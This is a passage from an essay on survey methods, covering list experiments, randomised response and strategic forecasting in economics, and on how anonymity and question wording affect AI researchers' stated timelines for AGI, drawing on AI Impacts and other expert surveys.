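If a randomly chosen control group sees J neutral statements and the treatment group sees the same J plus the sensitive one, the neutral statements add the same amount to both averages, give or take random error. The remaining difference estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies:

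share = (average count with J + 1 statements) − (average count with J statements)

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The control list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters nearby or meeting a politician personally. One treatment group's list added receiving money from a party or politician, and another's added voting for a party or politician because of such money. In the published counts, the control group averaged 1.73 items and the two treatment groups 1.93 and 1.96, which implies that about 20% received money and 23% voted a certain way because of it.

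These figures can't both be exactly right, since anyone who sold a vote for money must have received money. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the contradiction is only noise. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money as the list implied, but far fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote.

The method assumes that respondents count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. Blair and colleagues had enough data to check the second assumption in 166 list experiments, and 160 passed. If every statement applies to a respondent, the maximum count reveals their answer, so a good list includes a statement that is true of almost nobody. A list hides a respondent's answer from others but not from the respondent, so it doesn't correct for self-deception, which Jessica Taylor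 thought was the more common problem with short timelines.

The main cost is noise. Only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the neutral ones add variation to every answer. With 2,000 respondents and typical lists, Blair and colleagues calculate that the standard error, which measures the typical random error in an estimate, is 4.1 percentage points, against 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. For a sample of 1,000, a direct question gives the more accurate answer unless its bias exceeds 5.6 points. (This is the figure in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later note that corrects eleven slips in the article's text and leaves its main table and conclusions unchanged.)

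### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not. They analysed the 264 that had both a list estimate and a direct answer and where researchers had expected people to misreport. The table gives the direct answer minus the list estimate, in percentage points. A negative number means people hid something when asked directly, and a positive number means they claimed something that wasn't true of them.

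| Subject | What researchers expected people to do | Average gap (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Hide it | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Claim it | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Hide it | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hide it | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hide it | −1 (−8 to +6) | 16 |
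| Tolerance about sexual orientation | Claim it | −2 (−19 to +14) | 5 |
| Opposing an authoritarian regime | Hide it | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Supporting an authoritarian regime | Claim it | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| All subjects, hiding expected | Hide it | −4 (−5 to −2) | 196 |
| All subjects, claiming expected | Claim it | +12 (+8 to +15) | 68 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically below 10 percentage points. The near-zero results for prejudice surprised them, since researchers had long assumed that people conceal it from interviewers. The largest gap is in support for authoritarian regimes, whose citizens may fear prison. Kuran's theory best describes situations like this one, and AI researchers risk much less by saying what they think.

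The bias in a single study can differ widely from these averages. For support of authoritarian regimes, Blair and colleagues expect the true bias in a new study to fall anywhere between −14 and +42 points. The averages near zero are also imprecise, because many of the experiments were too small. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list did. Blair and colleagues say they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects, but not smaller ones. They also suspect that some researchers never wrote up list experiments that found no bias, though not every such result would have disappointed them.

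### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed another way to hide individual answers, called randomised response. In a common version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6 whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it, but the researcher can use the odds to estimate the true share. If 36.7% say yes, then 16.7% did so because they rolled a 1, and the remaining 20% came from the two-thirds who answered honestly, so the true share is 30%. At that share, the method needs about two and a half times as many people as a direct question for the same precision, which is fewer than a list experiment needs. But it works only if people follow the die, and someone whose honest answer is "no" may refuse to say "yes" after rolling a 1.

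### What a test on AI researchers would need

Braghieri's participants were undergraduates, and the research that Blair and colleagues analyse in detail concerns voters and citizens. Neither measured what AI researchers say about AGI. The simplest direct test would copy Braghieri's design, asking AI researchers whether HLMI has at least a 50% chance of existing by a year such as 2040 and telling a random half that their answers would appear under their names.

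Suppose that 40% say yes anonymously and 30% say yes under their own names. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group.

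A list experiment could ask about misstatement itself, using the earlier example of a researcher who gave a journalist a later date than she believed. If the true share is 10%, the number per group needed to tell it from zero is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the counts and d is the share to detect. With σ = 1 and d = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, or roughly 3,140 in all. That is more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of about 15%. Researchers could halve the number by giving everyone two lists with different neutral statements and adding the sensitive statement to only one list, chosen at random. Even then, it would be hard to recruit enough staff from a single AI company.

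The same formula applies if researchers ask for a median year and compare the averages of the two groups. To detect a shift of 0.24 standard deviations, as in Braghieri's first wave, they need about 270 people per group. To detect a shift of 0.1, typical of his later estimates for single statements, they need about 1,570. A test with 350 people per group could find a large effect but would probably miss one the size of most of his estimates.

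The test should treat academics and company staff as separate experiments, in case one population states dates earlier than it believes and the other states later ones. With two groups of 350 in each experiment, that makes 1,400 people. The test would also need to ask about both an early year and a late one, like the survey Alexander suggested.

A test on researchers should also assign them to the named or anonymous version only after they have agreed to take part, as Braghieri did with students. If the invitations differed, people with unpopular dates might refuse the named version more often, and the groups would no longer be alike. The test should count everyone who drops out after learning that their name will appear, because those refusals measure self-censorship.

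Braghieri's false threat to publish the public group's answers would be riskier with AI researchers. They are a small community, and if they found out, they might not trust the next promise of anonymity. It would be better to publish the named answers as announced. The anonymous group should answer few questions about themselves, since an employer, a job title and a country can be enough to identify someone.

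### From students and voters to experts giving a date

Blair and colleagues say that sensitive questions produce bias only when respondents have some person or organisation in mind, believe that it could learn their answer and that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some harm from giving a different one. The harm may be embarrassment or the loss of money or a job. In studies of Russian voters, for example, researchers have suggested that respondents worry about their employers.

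On this account, a professor who trusts an anonymous survey has no reason to misstate her timeline. Her department can read what she says in a newspaper interview, but that matters only if her colleagues care which date she gives and can do something about it. Many probably don't care. An engineer who answers her own company's confidential poll may doubt that her answers will stay confidential, and her employer can affect her career. So the promise of secrecy probably matters more for polls of company staff than for surveys of professors.

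If the median years that a department's members give for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years, Braghieri's shifts of 0.05 to 0.24 standard deviations would move the average public date by about one to four years. Company leaders often give dates around 2030, about 17 years before the large survey's median of 2047, so misstatement on this scale would explain only a small part of the gap. The calculation is crude, because real answers about AGI include a few dates centuries away, which increase the standard deviation, and because a professional may care more about her reputation than a student does about her standing among strangers.

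A gap between public and private answers is also harder to interpret when experts give dates than when students give opinions. Blair and colleagues assume that each respondent has one true answer to report. That is reasonable when the question is whether someone sold a vote, but a researcher without a settled timeline may give a later date in public only because the setting makes her think of different considerations.

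Unlike an opinion about statues, a forecast can also turn out to be wrong. A researcher who expects others to hold her to a date may check her reasoning more carefully before she gives it. If people give later dates under their names than they do anonymously, they may be ashamed of the early date, or they may think harder when their names are attached. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by telling a third group that their answers will be anonymous but that they will have to justify them in writing.

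Finally, Braghieri's students learned who would see their answers only after agreeing to take the survey, whereas a researcher can decline an interview before giving any date. An experiment on people who have agreed to answer could therefore find no gap between named and anonymous dates even if the researchers newspapers quote have very different timelines from those who decline interviews.

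## Named and anonymous forecasts in economics

Unlike Braghieri's students, the economists who forecast growth and inflation do so for a living. For decades they have given forecasts, sometimes with their names attached and sometimes without. *Business Week* and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* printed each forecast with the name of the forecaster or firm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters and publishes the forecasts without names. This survey is confidential in the sense defined earlier, although economists call it anonymous, because its staff give each forecaster a code number and can follow that person from one survey to the next.

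### Staying close and standing out

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) argue that forecasters who want to look well informed move towards the consensus, while those who want to beat their competitors move away from it.

The first motive, to seem competent, is less obvious. Suppose everyone knows that the average published date for AGI is 2050, while Dana's own research points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest estimate is 2040. If she says 2040, listeners who assume she is honest can infer that her research pointed to 2030, and she expects that to look ten years too early when AGI arrives. If she says 2045, the same listeners will conclude that her research pointed to 2040, the date she actually expects. Dana shades her forecast only to seem competent, unlike Morris's adviser, who shaded her advice to seem unbiased.

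Listeners who understand this will stop taking Dana's date literally. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain that forecasters who care only about their reputation can credibly convey the direction of their private evidence but not its strength. Dana's audience would believe that her evidence points to a date earlier than the consensus, but would learn nothing more from the exact year.

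To see the second motive, suppose a magazine offers $100,000, split equally among everyone who correctly names the period in which AGI will arrive. Ten forecasters enter, all with Dana's timeline of a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 40% from 2030 to 2040 and 50% later or never. Of the nine others, four have chosen the middle period and five the last.

| Dana's entry | Chance that it is right | Winners if it is | Her expected winnings |
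|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 10% | 1 | $10,000 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 40% | 5 | $8,000 |
| Later or never | 50% | 6 | $8,333 |

Dana does best by naming the period she thinks has a 90% chance of being wrong. Once she does, each of the ten expects $10,000 and none can gain by switching. They all believe the same thing, but a reader would think they held three different views and that Dana expected AGI within a few years.

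The entries split 1, 4 and 5, in proportion to the probabilities. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that this happens whenever forecasters care only about the publicity for being right. In their model, employers pay for both publicity and accuracy, and the more an employer values accuracy, the closer its forecasters stay to the average. The average stays about right if possible outcomes are spread evenly around it, because too many high forecasts make a low one more profitable.

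### Named forecasts by type of employer

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, which 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip* in the Decembers of 1976 to 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who sell their own names, should stray furthest. The working-paper version of the study gives these distances, in percentage points of growth and ignoring whether a forecast was too high or too low:

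| Employer | Firms | Average distance from consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 12 | 0.43 |
| Others, such as government agencies and insurers | 17 | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |

The groups fall in roughly the order the paper predicted, though type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in forecasts' distance from the consensus and less than 1% of the variation in direction. When high and low forecasts could cancel out, five of the six groups averaged within 0.1 points of the consensus. So the motive that Laster and colleagues describe can make public forecasts look more varied than private beliefs while barely changing their average. In the debate about AGI, that would produce more extreme forecasts on both sides, but not a 17-year gap between two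 groups' medians.

Standing out made the independent forecasters less accurate, since their errors were the largest of any group. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms were more accurate than the consensus in the first ten years, but none of them were in the next nine.

Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect, and forecasters could produce the same pattern without misstating their views. People with unusual views may set up on their own because no bank wants to employ them, or they may overrate their own analysis. Marinovic and colleagues estimate from *Business Week* forecasts for 1972 to 2004 that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, when 13% would have been right, so they departed from the shared expectation about twice as far as they should have. That fits a contest for attention,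 but Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits overconfidence. An overconfident forecaster believes her forecast and would give the same number anonymously.

### Forecasts without names

Owen Lamont studied whether economists change their forecasts strategically over their careers. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used *Business Week*'s forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which came from 118 economists and 15 economic models, and reasoned that a forecaster's age shouldn't matter if accuracy were the only goal. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, he reports that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established, and he concludes that they were managing their reputations.

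Tom Stark then looked for Lamont's pattern in the Philadelphia survey. His paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), reports results that contradict Lamont's and suggests that a methodological difference between the two surveys could explain the conflict. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because a veteran can't get noticed for a bold forecast if readers don't know who made it.

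Stark's test concerned experience, so it doesn't show whether independents forecast differently from the rest when their names are hidden. When names are published, they appear to do so outside *Blue Chip* as well. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, which also prints names. Its tests suggest that independents there made more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions.

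A simpler test compares the spread of forecasts in the two kinds of survey. If printing names makes people exaggerate, unnamed forecasts should lie closer together. Marinovic and colleagues found that the unnamed forecasts in the Philadelphia survey were further apart than the named ones in *Business Week*'s. One possible reason is that the unnamed forecasters exaggerated more, though Marinovic and colleagues say this needs more careful investigation. They also quote Dean Croushore, who wrote in 1993 that withholding names lets an economist forecast "what she really believes will happen" without pressure to conform. Croushore added that some economists thought the lack of accountability would make forecasters less accurate. Candour and carelessness would both widen the spread, so a wider spread doesn't show which of them caused it.

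People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the Philadelphia survey the numbers they have already prepared for public release. This saves work, and some may worry that the survey's editor would notice a difference. If forecasters do reuse their numbers, any strategic distortion in the public forecast carries over to the anonymous one. Similarly, an AI executive who has told reporters 2030 will probably write 2030 on a confidential form, so a match between the two is weak evidence that he believes it. A professor who has never given a date in public has no earlier answer to copy, so her survey answer is better evidence of her private view, if she has one.

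More recent work also finds signs that forecasters answer professional surveys strategically. *Biased surveys*, a 2023 presentation, tests whether they make full use of the previous round's average, which all of them can see. Neglecting it makes sense for a forecaster who wants to differ from the others, but not for one who cares only about accuracy. The presentation reports that forecasters give the average too little weight and interprets this as deliberate differentiation. Overconfidence in their own analysis would produce a similar pattern here too.

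*Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes an experiment in a monthly German survey of financial experts on how information about the spread of their peers' forecasts affects their own growth forecasts. If experimenters also published the names of a random half of the experts, they could see how much of the reaction is learning and how much is positioning.

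### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

A committee of Federal Reserve governors and regional bank presidents sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them, which it now does after about five years. Until then they had thought only the people in the room would know exactly what they said. The transcripts therefore show how the same committee talked before and after its members learned that the public would be able to read their words.

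Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publishing transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested that concern with a model of committee members who care about their careers and a dataset of dissent built from the transcripts. Members became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman once they knew that outsiders would read the discussion.

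The timing supports publicity as the cause, but comparing two periods gives weaker evidence than random assignment would. Greenspan's growing prestige in the 1990s could also have discouraged dissent. Members may have moved some of their arguments to private conversations before the meeting, in which case they disagreed more than the later transcripts show.

The committee's official statements reveal even less. Yuriy Gorodnichenko, an economist who has analysed the transcripts, writes that these statements typically sound unanimous even though the internal debates rarely are. He traces the disagreements more to members' different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy than to disputes over data. Like AGI timelines, those are beliefs about facts.

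The Fed's case is evidence of self-censorship, but it is a limited guide to AI researchers, most of whom never have to agree on a joint decision with a powerful chairman. The closest match is an AI company whose chief executive has already announced a date for AGI. A senior employee there who repeats that date or gives none may be behaving like a committee member who goes along with the chairman.

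### Forecasts that nobody can score for decades

A *Blue Chip* forecaster who predicted 1986 growth in December 1985 could compare the prediction with an official figure in January 1987. An expert who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2045 may have retired by the time anyone can check, and people may still disagree about whether the systems of 2045 qualify as AGI.

The models give different predictions of what forecasters do when nobody can check their forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues say that if the outcome were never observable and forecasters cared only about their reputations, they would always repeat the consensus, because departing from it could only reveal errors in their information. Their chapter also cites evidence that stock analysts follow the crowd more closely when they forecast further ahead, though still over far shorter horizons than those of AGI forecasts.

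That prediction assumes that forecasters don't know how good their information is. If they do, a bold forecast can signal knowledge. The chapter cites a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which an audience judges a manager by her decision, without seeing the outcome, and she exaggerates. An engineer who has worked on unreleased systems has a better idea of how good her information is than a professor asked about AGI outside her speciality does. So the lack of scoring could draw academics towards their consensus and push company staff away from theirs.

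Delay also affects which dates forecasters name when they compete for attention. Suppose that Dana and her nine rivals in the magazine's competition don't care about winning a prize after 2040. Nobody will then choose "later or never". Two of them will name the period up to 2029 and eight will name 2030 to 2040, which gives each the same expected winnings. All ten public dates will be 2040 or earlier, although every forecaster still thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will come later or never. Economic forecasters don't face this problem, because high and low forecasts for a given year can be checked on the same day.

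The competition assumes no penalty for a wrong answer, which roughly matches how Laster and colleagues describe the business press. They say the press celebrates the most accurate forecaster and has little reason to embarrass the worst, who might then stop taking part. AI forecasters can't count on that, as Kokotajlo found when newspapers reported that he had postponed his date. A forecaster who names an early date can be publicly proved right or wrong before the others.

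Forecasters can get attention without being accurate. Laster and colleagues discuss what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the desktop card index, in which a forecaster becomes known as a permanent optimist or pessimist so that journalists will call whenever they need that view. Such a forecaster's predictions would be consistently high or low. Commentators on AGI often show a similar consistency, but sincere conviction would have the same result.

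All of these motives concern a forecaster's distance from the consensus, and GDP forecasters have little reason to prefer one side of it, but some other forecasters do. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange rate forecasts leaned towards whatever outcome would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito left open whether the forecasters were shading their numbers deliberately or had come to believe what suited their employers. Marinovic and colleagues report that stock analysts tend to be too optimistic about the companies they cover, partly because their own firms want business from those companies, and that the more optimistic analysts have had more successful careers even after allowing for accuracy. An employee with shares in an AI company is more like these forecasters than like a *Blue Chip* economist, so the absence of a consistent bias in *Blue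 Chip* is weak evidence about her forecasts.

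## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Conference organisers polled AI researchers about their timelines before regular surveys began in 2016. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The audience answered with wireless voting devices. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 were for "never".

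Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published those votes and two smaller polls that come close to comparing named and anonymous answers. At a 2009 conference for people who favour pursuing AGI directly, 21 participants filled in paper forms that were not anonymous. They gave a 50% chance of machines passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. At a 2011 conference with many of the same people, 35 participants filled in anonymous forms, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The anonymous date was five to ten years later, as one would expect if enthusiasts exaggerate in front of other enthusiasts. But the milestone and some of the participants had also changed, and samples this small could differ by as much through chance.

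Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a higher standard.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
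| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four groups | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Three groups gave dates around 2050, but the overall median was 2040 because people from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and people who knew them were more likely to reply. The 2040 median therefore mostly reflects the views of the people who were easiest to reach, rather than those of AI experts as a whole in 2013.

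### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts avoided this problem by inviting researchers based on their publications rather than the meetings they attended. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. In 2023, it contacted everyone it could find who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals. Its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, covered the same six. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

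| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In the first survey, in 2016, the two medians were 2061 and 2138. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and most of the change came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the latest survey, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents. Their answers are almost two years old, so they are a poor comparison for company executives' statements in 2026.

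These medians are the years when the average forecast reached 50%, not the middle respondent's date. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, like Dana's 10%, 50% and 90% years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with a long tail to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. They entered "never" as 100 million years, which lowers the average in every year. If a tenth of respondents said "never", the other nine tenths would have to average 55.6% before the combined forecast reached 50%. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their calculations, which makes their medians slightly earlier.

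The combined 2023 forecast also included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so a professor who warned a newspaper that it might arrive by then could have been as consistent with the survey as one who spoke of the 2040s.

### How the question changed the answer

In the 2023 survey, the same population of researchers gave very different dates in the same month, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked.

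| What respondents estimated | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, naming the years in which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely | 2040 |
| HLMI, giving its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years | 2057 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, both versions combined | 2116 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which Grace and colleagues used one definition of HLMI and randomly assigned each respondent to one version of the question, with over 800 in each group. Respondents asked for years gave a median date 17 years earlier than those asked for probabilities, and the same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is closer to what researchers think.

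Journalists also ask for AGI forecasts in two ways without noticing, sometimes requesting a year ("When do you expect AGI?") and sometimes a probability ("Will we have AGI by 2040?"). If interviews work like the survey, the first question will tend to produce earlier dates than the second from equally honest people. The survey's 17-year difference is as large as the gap between the 2047 median and the dates around 2030 that company leaders often give. It is also several times larger than the audience effect of one to four years that Braghieri's experiments on students would suggest.

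The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is stranger because it makes little logical sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable too. Respondents even expected HLMI to arrive before machines could replace surgeons or AI researchers.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption. The question on full automation also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint also called *Thousands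 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added two guesses based on their trials of the questions. Respondents may have imagined physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks, or they may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them to ignore that.

The 69-year gap therefore comes from the definition, preamble and preceding questions together, not only from the choice between "tasks" and "occupations". It doesn't reflect secrecy or insincerity, since researchers answered both questions in the same survey under the same promise of anonymity. A writer can make academics seem complacent by quoting 2116 or alarmed by quoting 2040.

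About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the years went on, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later year. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers. They also asked how much thought respondents had given to when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". That supports the objection that many researchers have no settled private timeline to hide.

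### How well the surveys protected respondents

People usually call these surveys anonymous, but by the strict definition most of them were confidential.

Müller and Bostrom promised the most cited authors that "answers will be anonymous", but they sent each person a unique link and write that these links showed them who had responded. Respondents had to trust them not to connect names with answers. Müller and Bostrom couldn't tell which members of the Greek association had replied, because they could reach them only through a mailing list. The median answer was 2050 in both groups. With fewer than 30 replies in each, this is slight evidence, but it gives no sign that being identifiable made people more cautious.

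For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed private links and told recipients that they would anonymise the results. They paid each participant $50 or the equivalent, mostly through an outside company. They later collected public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents, including citations and employers, and checked whether it correlated with answers about HLMI. To do this, someone on the team must have been able to link at least some answers to the people who gave them.

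This probably matters little for a professor. Junior researchers have more to lose than senior ones, so if respondents had feared exposure, the two groups should have adjusted their dates differently. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in HLMI dates by number of citations or time in the field. But each group they compared had only about 35 to 65 people, so they would have missed anything but a large difference.

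An engineer at an AI company has more reason to worry, and her safest response is to ignore the email.

### Other recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The institute compared 264 panelists' answers with the same people's answers from nine months earlier, so it must keep some code that links each person's answers over time. The panel is therefore confidential in the same way as the Philadelphia Fed's survey of economists.

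Its experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI and its superforecasters 2047. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same article describes the bar differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

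The 2050 median is hard to compare with other medians partly because it is conditional. Panellists gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, for which the median was 80%, and then estimated when it would arrive if it did. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% overall chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation gives 62.5% in about 2057. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is the one to compare with the AI Impacts median.

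The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. This solves a problem with long-range forecasts, since a panel vote can settle who was right. But each date then includes a guess about how long other experts will take to agree. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and ten years of argument about it should answer 2045.

These features may explain why the institute's experts in 2026 gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents gave in 2024, even though the institute's definition should be easier to meet than HLMI. That definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change.

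An online poll by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 produced far earlier dates. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers took part. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer falls around 2029 to 2031.

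In the same year, two groups of experts gave medians about twenty years apart, and neither group was speaking publicly. The looser definition must explain part of the gap. The sample may also explain much of it, since people who answer a news site's poll about AI are unlikely to be typical.

In the same poll, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought AGI already existed or would come within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. Doubt about current methods therefore doesn't always mean a long timeline. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that sceptics often quote: 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association's question was about a method,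 and a respondent could think that scaling will fail and still expect something else to work by 2035.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey at University College London in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, offered no payment and got a response rate of 7.6%, with 4,260 responses in their final data. They deliberately didn't ask for dates, because they think forecasting questions hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. They asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining it. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Someone who agrees could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2300, so the answers don't directly measure timelines. They do show that about a quarter of respondents were willing to say AGI isn't inevitable, though few would call that an embarrassing view to express in a university.

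### Academics and industry researchers

If academics hide short timelines and company staff hide long ones, the two groups' timelines should be closer together in anonymous surveys than in public statements. The surveys provide limited evidence of this.

Grace and colleagues recorded whether a sample of their respondents worked in academia or industry. They tested whether this and other characteristics were associated with views on when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, and report that most showed no statistically significant association. They did not publish separate median dates for the two groups, but the groups had similar expectations of how good or bad HLMI would be. Academics gave a median probability of 10% to an extremely good outcome and industry researchers gave 12.75%, while both gave 5% to an extremely bad one.

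O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Contrary to stereotype, 7% of those in firms named hype, against 4% of those in universities. Hype was also a more common answer among respondents who doubted that AGI was inevitable (10%) than among those who thought it was (2%). So a small minority of people in firms privately think that their industry oversells itself, though they don't necessarily have long timelines. Researchers in firms were also more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

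Most of these industry researchers probably don't work at the companies whose forecasts make the news, since "industry" includes banks, carmakers and any other business that publishes AI papers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents the most advanced AI companies, which have published less and less in the conferences and journals it draws on. The surveys can suggest that a typical industry researcher has similar views to a typical academic, but they give little information about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, who have taken part in separate polls.

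Interviews reach those companies better. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers knew who was speaking, so the answers were not anonymous, and 25 people is a small sample. Still, the disagreement between the two groups persisted when they talked to researchers instead of reporters, as one would expect if much of it is sincere.

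### Who did not answer

In every large survey, at least two thirds of the people invited did not respond, and in most, 85% or more did not. If researchers with unusual timelines are less likely to respond, a survey's median will be wrong even if every answer is honest.

People who refuse to answer a survey may still state their views openly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and let them quote him. Dreyfus had been saying so publicly for decades, but his refusal still removed a late date, or a "never", from the results. Sarma and colleagues warn of the same bias: surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

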